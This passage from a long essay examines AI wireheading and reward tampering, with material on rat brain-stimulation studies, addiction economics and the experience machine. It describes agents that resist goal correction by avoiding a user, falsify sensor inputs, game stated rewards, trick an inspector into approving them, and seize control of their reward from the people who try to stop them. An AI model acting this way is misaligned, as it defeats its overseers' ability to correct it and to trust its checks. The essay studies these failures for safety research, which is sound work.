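The hedonistic robot installs the new function. The ignorant robot expects to go on cleaning either way, so it is indifferent and might install the function too. Only the realistic robot protects its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent avoids modifications that would matter, even when the agent can make any modification at any time. Hibbard had shown only that one such optimal policy exists, which left open the possibility that other optimal policies were less safe.

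The realistic agent protects whatever utility function it has. If that function values high counter readings, the robot will refuse to replace it and will still write 100 into the counter. Refusing even helps it keep tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat the manipulation of evidence as a separate problem, and the designers of the office robot would have to solve both.

Their proof also assumes that the agent's self-modifications do not directly affect what it observes. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will protect that mistake.

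### Rocks and diamonds

The reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues includes a small example in which this happens. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so the diamond setting should be +1 and the rock setting −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user stands on one tile of the grid, and the settings change to the correct values when the agent passes over that tile. Two other tiles represent the settings themselves, and if the agent steps on one, that setting flips between −1 and +1.

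A standard reward maximiser sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 each and collects everything. One rock and one diamond in the goal area then give it a reward of 2, although under the designers' rule the rock cancels out the diamond and the total is 0.

An alternative design judges plans by the agent's current reward function. At step k, a standard agent adds up the rewards it expects under the settings in force at each later step, whereas the alternative agent adds up the rewards that the settings at step k would give. Flipping a setting no longer makes a plan look better, because the agent still scores the plan by the old settings.

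The agent's next actions depend on whether it foresees that its goals may change. If it does, it is the realistic agent again. It predicts that passing the user would make it collect diamonds, which is a loss under its current function, so it avoids the user and the settings and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

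The rock collector behaves consistently and never touches its settings, yet it fails at its task. Everitt and colleagues also count its avoidance of the user as tampering, because the designers were relying on the agent to accept the correction. An observer could not tell this from the agent's movements alone. Everitt and colleagues say a standard description of the environment does not determine what counts as tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions the designers expect it to be right.

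The agent that ignores changes to its goals will do nothing to protect a good reward function from an accident. The result requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still feed that function false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, which Everitt and colleagues compare to pictures taped over a camera lens. When the agent walks to the goal area, the unaltered reward function counts the fakes and rewards it. They propose basing reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, an idea they take from Hibbard. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. They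 suggest combining it with judging plans by the current reward function, to protect both the function and its inputs.

### Value reinforcement learning

Writing down a utility function for a vague goal such as making people happy may be harder than rewarding good results. In value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of rewards by having the agent treat them as evidence about which utility function is correct. The agent starts with several candidates and a probability for each, and updates those probabilities as it receives rewards.

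This alone does not prevent wireheading, because the agent can manufacture the evidence. Suppose that a chess program can either keep its position level or lose on purpose, and that it can also fix its reward sensor at any value. It considers two utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Level position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good (false) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

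If the program loses and fixes the sensor at 1, only the second candidate fits the evidence. The program will then be certain that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1 and a level position at 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this kind always assigns actions the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state s that an action could lead to, the agent compares the probability B(r | s) that it will receive reward r with the probability C(r | s) that r is the state's true utility, according to its candidates. It may take the action only if the two probabilities are equal for every reward. When the program plans to lose with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to receive 1, so B(1 | s) is 1. But only the second candidate assigns a utility of 1 to a lost position, so C(1 | s) is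 1/3, and the rule excludes the plan.

For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where the sum runs over states and candidate utility functions. The reward has dropped out, and the agent can no longer gain by shifting its own beliefs. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the 0 for a level position, so the program tries not to lose. The designers never have to list the ways in which it might tamper.

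Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always fixed its reward at 3. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, which left its reward signal intact under most settings.

The constrained agent uses the same value function as the unconstrained agent, which tampers. It behaves well because the rule removes tampering from its options, so it never compares tampering with honest play. An observer therefore can't infer from its good behaviour that it prefers honest play, or tell how it would rank tampering if the constraint failed.

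The theorem applies to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists, and that B and C agree whenever the sensor is working properly. How to build an agent that meets the second condition is an open question, although Everitt and Hutter sketch a method that starts from a few situations in which designers know the sensor is sound. The rule can also permit some tampering. In the chess example, it allows the agent to fix its sensor at 0. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent gains nothing by doing so and is unlikely to do it by accident. A more serious problem would arise if one of the candidate utility functions assigned high utility to high reward readings themselves, because that candidate would fit any reward the agent received, whether or not the agent had tampered with the sensor.

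### Learning from experience

The agents in most of these examples already know, or strongly suspect, what tampering would do, but a learning agent has to find out. Ring and Orseau assume that theirs has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists. In practice, exploration can fail: in Aslanides's standard maze, an agent that relied on occasional random moves rarely found even the dispenser in 200 steps. An agent like this might never find a way to tamper, and we couldn't infer from its failure to tamper what it would do if it found one.

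Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much this matters. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that AI systems would come to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. The systems' rewards would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and human feedback could correct a reward function that was going wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proposal left the alignment problem unsolved, because a capable agent could find unwanted ways to increase its reward.

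The disagreement depends partly on whether correction will keep working as agents improve. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, correction works on the agent that ignores changes to its goals but fails on the one that foresees them. The learning method may influence which kind of agent results. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. A related method, SARSA, bases its estimate on the actions the agent actually takes afterwards. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses that suggest Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to their goals, while some forms of SARSA may produce agents that take those changes into account.

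Whether an agent wireheads also depends on how well it can plan. An agent that only repeats whatever has brought it reward must tamper once by accident before it can learn to do it again, which gives its designers a chance to notice. An agent that plans with a good model of its own hardware could predict the result, so its first attempt might be deliberate. In a 2019 paper revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues say that most systems of the time lacked the ability to tamper seriously. They see no reason in principle why a more capable reward maximiser would miss an opportunity that people can plainly see. Their argument applies only to systems that maximise reward, and training a system with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will pursue them.

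## When wireheading is a mistake by the agent's own standard

An agent that wireheads can fail its designers and still succeed by its own standard. If the office robot values only its counter reading and knows what tampering will do, it gets what it wanted. But people regret things they chose freely, and an agent that chooses to wirehead may also do badly by its own standard. It may be wrong about what the act will do, or one of its motives may drive it to act against others that matter more to it. The act may also change its preferences, so that it judges the result by different preferences from the ones it had when it chose.

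False belief is the easiest of these to deal with. The robot that wrongly believed its water tank was almost empty chose tampering, which was worth 100 to it, when cleaning would have been worth 168, so it lost 68 by its own utility function. An engineer can check for this error by correcting the robot's belief about the tank and changing nothing else. If the robot then cleans, its earlier choice was a mistake, whatever the firm thinks about the floor. If the water gauge was faulty and the robot had every reason to trust it, the robot reasoned well and was unlucky, but it still lost 68.

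An agent that uses a delusion box isn't necessarily making this error. Its observations become false only after it has chosen to use the box, and it may have predicted those observations exactly.

### Rats that chose stimulation over food

Most of the evidence about creatures that wirehead comes from rats. Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward* how James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the rewarding effect of brain stimulation at McGill University in 1953, after an electrode missed its target in a rat's brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was giving the rat quarter-second shocks with a hand-held button when he noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had last received one. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would press a lever to deliver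 the current themselves.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes follow-up experiments in which a rat in a small box could press a pedal to receive at most half a second of current. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 with the electrode in certain places. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and endured more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

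Olds wondered whether the pressing was only a compulsion caused by a cramped box, so he made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, although they had received no current yet that day. The rats had learned where the stimulation was and went to get it.

Rats with unlimited access to a brain-stimulation lever do not seem to press it until they starve, contrary to the popular story. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat with a working lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. A rat that had stopped eating entirely could hardly have kept this up for so long.

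The finding that some rats starved themselves comes from a narrower set-up, in Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965). As Shizgal describes it, the rats could get food only in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and they pressed the lever for stimulation instead of eating. Shizgal adds in *On the neural computation of utility* that this was their only chance to eat each day.

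Rats don't always choose stimulation over food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered five hungry rats repeated choices between half a second of stimulation and one or two sugar pellets. They tested five strengths of stimulation over 20 sessions, each with up to 100 free choices. The rats either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference. The sample was small, and the conditions were milder than in 1965, because the experimenters used the lowest current that kept each rat pressing briskly and fed the rats after every session.

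Choices also depend on how much work a reward takes. Shizgal cites a 1981 experiment by Hursh and Natelson in which rats could get food and brain stimulation only in the test chamber. As each reward took more presses, the rats' demand for stimulation fell steeply, while their demand for food held almost steady. A shopper might likewise spend more on wine than on bread while both are cheap, and give up the wine first when prices rise. An economist could fit a coherent ranking to such a shopper's choices, and perhaps to the rats'.

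The starving rats may have mistaken the current for food. Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic substitutability of electrical brain stimulation, food, and water*, varied the relative effort required for each of the three rewards and measured how readily rats switched between them. Shizgal reports that food and water were poor substitutes for each other, but that stimulation was a good substitute for either. He thinks the rat knows that the lever delivers something valuable but can't tell what it is. However, the current does not seem to satisfy hunger. Rossi and Stutz, in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, found that stimulation the rats had not worked for did not substantially reduce how much they ate or drank. The rats that neglected food for the lever were probably still hungry while they pressed it.

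Alternatively, the current may corrupt the rat's estimate of what the lever is worth. In a common method of machine learning, a program compares the reward it predicted with the reward it received and uses the difference to correct its estimates. Bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine cells resemble this difference. If the electrode produces such a burst at every press, the rat will keep raising its estimate of the lever's value, becoming what Shizgal calls "the victim of a hallucination of value". In its original form, this account implies that the estimates should eventually reach their ceiling for weak and strong currents alike, yet experienced rats still choose the stronger one. To fix this, Shizgal suggests that the rat's growing expectation of the reward comes to suppress the burst, which stops the estimates from rising.

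To show that a rat has failed by its *own* standard, we need to find some other attitude of the rat's that its choice went against. Calling the value a hallucination just because the current does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction judges the rat by what its reward system evolved to do, much as the firm judges the robot by what it built the robot to do.

### Wanting and liking

The best-known candidate comes from research on addiction. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain's dopamine systems produce "wanting" for drugs and other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them, which they call "liking". *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) restates the second half of the theory, which is that drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time in some vulnerable people, who come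 to "want" the drug more without liking it any more.

*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes ordinary wanting from "wanting" in quotation marks. Ordinary wanting is a desire with a goal that the person could state, such as getting home before dark. "Wanting" is an urge set off by cues associated with a reward, and it need not involve a stated goal. A smoker can want to quit in the ordinary sense and "want" a cigarette at the same moment.

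Rats can't report what they enjoy, so experimenters watch how they react to food in their mouths, for example whether they lick their lips. Rats will press a lever to stimulate certain sites in their brains, but Shizgal reports that stimulating those sites does not strengthen these reactions and may even weaken them. In people, partly blocking dopamine production reduced craving for a drug but did not consistently reduce the euphoria they reported. Long-term users also describe strong cravings for drugs that no longer give them a high.

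Researchers have contested some of this. Shizgal notes objections to the interpretation of the rat experiments, and some of the early patients who stimulated their own brains described the experience as pleasurable, although the meaning of their reports is disputed. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the separation as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with the dopamine system. That limits how far the theory applies to everyday choices, but it matters less for wireheading, since stimulating the brain with an electrode is also artificial interference.

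If the separation between wanting and enjoying is real, it weakens a familiar argument from revealed preference. Suppose a man says that he would rather play the piano than watch television, but watches television every evening. A strict reading of his choices implies that he prefers television and is deceiving himself or others about the piano. But he may really enjoy the piano more and still feel a stronger urge to watch television when he sits down. His account of what he enjoys would then be true, even though an economist could correctly predict that he will watch television.

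This argument doesn't affect the formal theory of utility, because a utility function that represents choices was never meant to measure pleasure. It applies to the inference from "he chose it" to "it was best by his own standard". Enjoyment isn't automatically the right standard either. A novelist may be miserable at her desk and still care more about finishing the book than about feeling good, so an observer who judged her by her pleasure instead of her choices would also misjudge her.

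### Rational addiction and cue-triggered mistakes

Some economists deny that addiction requires any mistake. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled an addict who looks ahead and makes the best plan available. Past consumption builds up a stock S, which decays at a rate δ and grows with current consumption c:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + cₜ.

Utility at each moment depends on how much of the good the person consumes now (c), the stock built up from past consumption (S), and everything else the person consumes. A good is addictive if a larger stock makes an extra unit more attractive, and harmful if a larger stock also makes life worse. The addict knows all this from the start and takes up the habit only if the plan as a whole is worth it. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that they would be even unhappier without the drug.

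If the theory is right, people should smoke less today when they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because the habit they are building will be more expensive to keep. In 1994, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found evidence of this in American cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise would cut smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi pointed out in 2001 that a smoker who looks ahead and also lacks self-control would respond to future prices too, so this response doesn't rule out a lack of self-control.

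Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built this into a model in 2004. Their addict is sometimes in a "cold" state, where she weighs the consequences of each option, and sometimes in a "hot" state, where she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. She knows that cues in her surroundings can switch her from cold to hot and that a history of use makes the switch more likely, and she plans around this.

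Suppose that a former drinker values an evening's drinking at −5 and an evening without it at 0. The short way home passes a bar and saves her time worth 1. If there is a 40% chance that the sight of the bar will put her in the hot state, the short way is worth

1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1,

so she takes the long way. If the chance is only 10%, the short way is worth 0.5 and she risks it. An observer who saw her drinking on one of the unlucky evenings would conclude that she had ranked drinking above going home. But her detours are choices too, and they make little sense unless she ranks drinking below it. Some people with alcohol problems go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink.

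Bernheim and Rangel decide which choices to set aside using evidence about the process behind them. They argue that the dopamine system normally forecasts how rewarding something will be, and that addictive drugs act on it directly and inflate the forecast. The hot choices are therefore poor evidence of what the person prefers, even if they turn out well. In later work they generalised the idea. An option x counts as better than y only if the person never picks y when x is available, under any condition the analyst has not excluded. When the hot evenings are included, the former drinker sometimes drinks and sometimes goes home, so neither option counts as better. Going home counts as better once those evenings are excluded. An analyst may exclude a condition only with evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences.

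This rule is principled, but what it counts as a mistake depends heavily on the science of addiction. In a 2001 model by the economist David Laibson, cues make consumption more valuable at the time, so responding to them need not be a mistake. If Robinson and Berridge are right, "wanting" is not a forecast of pleasure, and a drink that Bernheim and Rangel would attribute to a false prediction would instead result from a conflict between motives. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* makes this distinction less clear by describing incentive sensitization as a failure to compute a drug's value correctly, whether or not the user endorses the result.

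### Staying in the experience machine

Someone can also reject wireheading while thinking clearly and holding correct beliefs. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in surveys published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and being offered a chance to leave. He varied what he told them about their real lives.

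| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected |
|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No information | 46% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality outweighed everything else, nearly everyone should have left in all three cases. If only pleasant experience mattered, most people should have accepted the Monaco offer. De Brigard suggests that people are attached to the life they already have, which would lead many to refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it.

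The respondents were answering about imagined lives and had nothing to lose. Some of those who stayed may also have been thinking of friends and family they would have to leave behind. Still, the surveys give reason not to read too much into either refusal. A person who declines to plug in may care deeply about reality or may simply be reluctant to give up what she has, and her choice alone does not show which.

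### Preferences that change through the choice

De Brigard's respondents kept their own preferences, but wireheading might change an agent's preferences, much as a hypothetical operation might leave a composer perfectly content to sit in a chair all day.

| Judged by her preferences | Composing | Sitting in the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 10 | 2 |
| After the operation | 0 | 50 |

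She would call accepting the operation a mistake beforehand and the best decision of her life afterwards. The 50 can't be compared with the 10, because the numbers in each row only rank the options within that row.

Her later contentment can't settle the question either. The operation produced it along with the behaviour, and a different operation could have made her equally pleased to count ceiling tiles. If she had declined, she would have kept composing and been glad of that. She would approve of either choice afterwards, so her approval gives no reason to pick one over the other. The same goes for resistance to being disconnected. Shizgal describes rats that rush back to the lever as soon as an experimenter interrupts the current, but the current itself produces a drive to continue.

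Rats, however, usually stop pressing soon after the lever stops working, so they are not a clear case of lasting change. Shizgal describes one that lies down and yawns after a few unrewarded trials. The long-lasting sensitization that Robinson and Berridge describe in drug users is closer to the composer's operation.

Still, earlier preferences should not always win, because people often don't know what they are turning down. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences, such as having a first child, change what people care about and can't be properly imagined in advance. A parent who is glad she had a child may have learned something she could not have learned any other way. To distinguish learning from a mere change of preference, we could ask whether the earlier person would choose differently if she had the information alone. If the composer understood exactly how pleasant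 the chair would be and still declined, her later contentment is evidence of a new preference, not of anything she had overlooked.

Even if she would approve of each small step toward the chair when she came to it, it doesn't follow that she would approve of the last one now. She might welcome a slight lift in mood, then another, until she reached the chair, but her preferences would change with each step. If she can foresee the whole sequence, she has a reason by her own standard to refuse the first step, however pleasant it looks.

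Becker and Murphy's addict never faces this problem. Cravings grow with the stock S, but S is an input to a single utility function that the addict keeps for life, so the addict judges by the same standard before and after becoming addicted. The addiction counts as rational largely because of this assumption.

### Which mistakes an artificial agent could make

Any agent that predicts the results of its actions can hold a false belief about tampering. The natural test for this kind of mistake is to correct the belief and see whether the agent still tampers. Engineers can often learn more about a machine's mistake than a person's, because they can read out what the machine's planner predicted before it acted.

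A robot can have two concerns without its motives conflicting. If it values both clean floors and high readings, and tampers because the reading is worth slightly more to it, it has made a trade-off that it has no reason to regret. A conflict could arise if two parts of the robot both controlled its actions. Suppose one part plans with an accurate model, and scores cleaning at 168 and tampering at 100. Another part repeats actions that were followed by high readings in the past, and it takes over whenever the counter's access panel is open. Correcting this robot's beliefs would change nothing, because its planner's beliefs are already correct. Evidence of the conflict would be a mismatch between the planner's scores and the robot's actions, or precautions such as locking the panel while the planner was still in control.

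An agent that can rewrite its own goals can change its preferences, and formal models of self-modification show that whether this is a mistake by the agent's own standard depends on how it judges its future. The hedonistic robot that installs an easier utility function makes no such mistake, but the ignorant robot that installs the same function makes an error of prediction and loses a week of clean floors.

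Engineers can save a copy of a software agent before it modifies itself, then show the copy an accurate record of what followed and ask it to choose again. If the copy refuses the modification, even though its altered successor is content, that is good evidence that the original made a mistake by the standard it held when it chose. If the copy still makes the modification, that is some evidence that the original was not mistaken, provided the record informed the copy without retraining it.

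## Intended objective, stated reward and learned goal

A robot can tamper without making a mistake by its own standard and still do something its designers never wanted. Suppose the office robot can also sweep everything off the desks into the bin, including documents the staff need. The firm's rule awards a point for each unit of cleanliness, so clearing the desks scores 10. The firm would consider the result a disaster, worth perhaps −20.

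| Option | Value to the firm | Score under the stated rule | Counter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Clear the desks | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A different option ranks first in each column. A robot that pursued the intended objective would clean, one that pursued the stated reward would clear the desks, and one that pursued the reward signal would tamper.

The intended objective and the stated reward differ because of how the firm wrote the rule. The firm wanted an office its staff could work in, but it rewarded cleanliness as a stand-in and forgot about the documents. A robot that clears the desks is gaming the reward, and its counter correctly adds 10 points.

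The stated reward and the reward signal can differ because of the machinery that converts a morning's work into a number. Under the stated rule, tampering earns 0 whatever the counter reads. The two can also differ without any action by the robot, for example if a jammed sensor makes the counter read 10 when the floor is filthy.

The gap between the reward signal and the learned goal comes from training. Suppose the engineers trained the robot in a mock-up office with bare desks and a locked panel over the counter. It could only clean or idle, and all three columns match for those actions, so training would have favoured a robot with any of the three goals equally. If clean floors in the mock-up were always shiny, training would also have favoured a robot that had learned to make floors shine. In the real office, that robot might wax over the dirt, even though nobody wanted this and no rule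 rewarded it.

The ranking an observer infers from the robot's choices is at best an estimate of its learned goal. If the robot tampers, its choice matches the ranking in the counter column. An observer who took this ranking to be the designers' reward would wrongly conclude that their rule awards points for high readings.

### True and substitute utility

In 2012 Anja Heinisch tried to find a definition of wireheading that would cover rats, drug users and machines. An agent rarely has the computing power to evaluate its options fully, so it relies on a substitute utility function that is easier to compute and usually agrees with the true one. The agent applies the substitute to its model of reality, whereas true utility depends on reality itself. In Heinisch's definition, an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between substitute and true utility. It wireheads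 itself if it deliberately creates or seeks such discrepancies.

On an ordinary morning, the office's cleanliness and the robot's counter reading both equal 8. After tampering, cleanliness is 0 and the reading is 100. If cleanliness is the robot's true utility and the reading is a substitute for it, the robot has exploited the difference between them. But the definition doesn't specify that cleanliness is the true utility. If the reading is the true utility, there is no discrepancy and the robot hasn't wireheaded.

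Readers raised this problem at once. One asked whether a man who had an electrode put in his brain could avoid being called a wirehead by signing a statement that his true utility function was the one the electrode maximised. Another suggested that anyone who uses birth control is a wirehead. Heinisch answered that this is true only for people who consider genetic fitness their true utility function.

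Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when a person wireheads, one part of the personality gets its way at the expense of the others, but the AI in Heinisch's examples has no such division. It performs exactly as its programmers defined it, and it counts as wireheaded only because they intended something else. This mostly matches the choice-based verdict that the AI is working correctly, although Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, would certainly not want to run it.

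Revealed preference can't supply the missing true utility. Heinisch half-jokingly offered, as a last resort, a utility function that fits any behaviour. If that were the true utility, no agent could wirehead, because whatever it did would count as the best possible result.

### A narrow measurement channel

Armstrong's later definition, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), is based on a goal and something intended to measure it, not on the agent's own utility. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel, which then no longer measures the goal.

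Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. It might rewrite its reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to send down the wire. It might also take over the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in extra air. Armstrong counts all of these as clear cases of wireheading. The barometers in the domes are still accurate, but they measure the air pumped in around them instead of the weather.

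The AI could also raise the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. This would be a terrible failure, because the designers presumably wanted higher pressure so that people could enjoy better weather. But Armstrong doubts that it is wireheading, because the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, which is as large as what the designers cared about. He objects that Heinisch's definition would include this case if the AI's model of the air left out its chemical composition. He thinks her definition comes close to covering every failure in which an agent pursues a proxy for the real goal.

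The word "narrow" leaves room for borderline cases. If the domes grew and merged until they enclosed the planet, clear wireheading would turn gradually into something else. One reader replied that an AI would be unlikely to build domes of an intermediate size, because no reasonably simple utility function favours them. That may be true, but the definition would still have no exact boundary, however rarely such cases arose.

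Armstrong also discusses an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. He argues that this is probably not wireheading, since hitting targets is most of what there is to do in the game. If an AI found a similar loop in *SimCity*, where the score reflects building and running an entire city, he would be more inclined to call it wireheading.

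By this definition, the office robot wireheads when it writes 100 into its counter, because the counter is a single register and the goal concerns a whole office. It also wireheads if it covers its camera to avoid seeing mess. Clearing the desks isn't wireheading, because it changes the office itself. The definition classifies these cases without reference to the robot's preferences, but someone still has to specify the goal.

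### The inspector and the button

An example in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) shows most clearly why that choice matters. A company has built an AI and invited a man to help test it. He is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether he presses it. The AI tricks him into pressing it, which looks like a plain case of wireheading.

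Now suppose that the man is a meddlesome government inspector whom the company wants to keep away from its research. The company wants him to press the button so that he will leave. When the AI tricks him, it does what its owners hoped for, and Armstrong concludes that no wireheading has taken place. The software and its behaviour are the same in both versions, but here the owners want the button press itself, whereas in the earlier version it stood in for something else they wanted.

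An observer who recorded every choice the AI made would have identical records for the two versions, and so would infer identical preferences. The versions differ in what the owners want, so whether the AI wireheaded can't depend on its revealed preferences alone.

A company's approval doesn't make the trick acceptable. The government sent the inspector to check the AI, and by the government's standard the AI corrupted the check. People with different goals can agree on everything the AI did and still disagree about whether it wireheaded.

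The agent itself can also judge whether it is working correctly. One reader compared wireheading to heroin use, which may look like a failure to an observer but feel to the user like getting what they want. Armstrong mostly agreed, but said he had done things, such as reading the news, that he didn't want to do before, during or after.

### Reward as a message or as the goal

Designers usually use reward to tell an agent about something else, such as whether a floor is clean. An agent that has to infer from the rewards what the designers care about may get it wrong. If they send a large reward to signal that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that, in an idealised setting, no observation can correct this mistake.

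Suppose a version of the office robot doesn't know whether its reward depends on how clean the floor is or on the number in the counter. As long as the robot cleans, both hypotheses predict a reward of 8, so even years of good work won't show which is right. The robot can test them by writing 100 into the counter while the floor is dirty. If it then receives a reward of 100, the floor hypothesis has made a false prediction. The counter hypothesis can't fail in the same way, because every reward the robot observes has come through the counter.

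The test is also cheap. Suppose the robot gives the counter hypothesis a probability p and has five mornings ahead of it. If it cleans every day, it expects 40. If it spends the first morning on the test and then acts on the result, it expects 500 if the counter hypothesis is right and 32 if the floor hypothesis is. The test is worthwhile when

500p + 32(1 − p) > 40,

which means whenever p is above about 1.7%. With a hundred mornings ahead, the threshold falls below 0.1%. A robot that cares only about today should tamper only if p is above 8%, which is one reason that researchers have proposed building short-sighted agents.

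Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to reach their conclusion about advanced agents:

- The agent can form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person can.
- It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that the designers want it to learn.
- It can test the hypotheses at little cost.
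- If nobody can show that taking control of the reward is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- It can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it.

From these, Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that humanity would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent were deployed.

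Cohen has acknowledged that some of the assumptions fail for some systems. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards has good reason to explain its rewards by the rules of chess, because explaining them by the contents of a computer's memory would require the further assumption that a computer exists. A robot that works among people and machines already has to model them, so including a reward counter adds little to its model.

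The argument also concerns agents that take their goal from the rewards they observe. By contrast, a robot that already valued clean floors could write 100 into its counter and conclude only that it had broken the counter. The value-learning agent of Everitt and Hutter would face the same problem as the reward-driven agents if one of its candidate utility functions favoured high readings, so its designers would have to exclude that candidate from the start.

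### The stated reward as evidence of intent

A robot could instead learn from the rule that its designers wrote. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. They assume that designers choose a rule because it works well in the environment they have in mind, and that it may not work well anywhere else. The robot therefore reasons backwards from the rule to what the designers probably intended:

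P(intent | rule) ∝ P(rule | intent) × P(intent).

The last term is how likely each intent was before the robot saw the rule. For the middle term, let V(rule, intent) be how well a robot that followed the rule would do, judged by the intent, in the environment the designers had in mind. Then

P(rule | intent) = exp(βV(rule, intent)) / Σ exp(βV(rule′, intent)),

where the sum runs over all the rules they might have written and a higher β means that they choose more carefully.

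Suppose the office engineers could have rewarded either cleanliness or speed, and chose cleanliness. In the mock-up office, each rule would have produced a result worth 2 to designers who wanted what it rewarded and 0 to designers who wanted the other. With β = 1, designers who wanted clean floors would have chosen the cleanliness rule with probability 0.88, and designers who wanted speed would have chosen it with probability 0.12.

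The robot also considers that the designers might want clean floors but a dry server room. The mock-up had no server room, so designers who wanted this would also have chosen the cleanliness rule with a probability of 0.88. If the robot started with the three intents equally likely, it now gives 47% to clean floors, 47% to clean floors with a dry server room, and 6% to speed.

The real office has a server room. Mopping it is worth 3 on the first of these accounts, −50 on the second and, say, 0 on the third. The average is negative, so the robot leaves the room alone. A robot that followed the rule literally would have mopped it for the points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a simulated robot that came across lava, which its designers had not thought about. The robot planned for the worst of the intents its designers might plausibly have had, and went around the lava.

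This approach removes one reason to tamper. The robot's evidence is the rule that the engineers chose, and writing 100 into the counter doesn't change that choice. However, they wrote the rule for an office where the panel was locked and the counter always matched the floor, so engineers who secretly wanted high readings might have written the same rule. The rule therefore doesn't exclude that intent, and the robot must consider it unlikely from the start.

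The formula also depends on assumptions about how designers choose rules. If the engineers copied their rule from an old project without much thought, it is weaker evidence of their intent than a high β would imply. An observer who infers the robot's preferences from its choices must likewise make assumptions about how the robot chooses.

### Reward that shapes a system without becoming its goal

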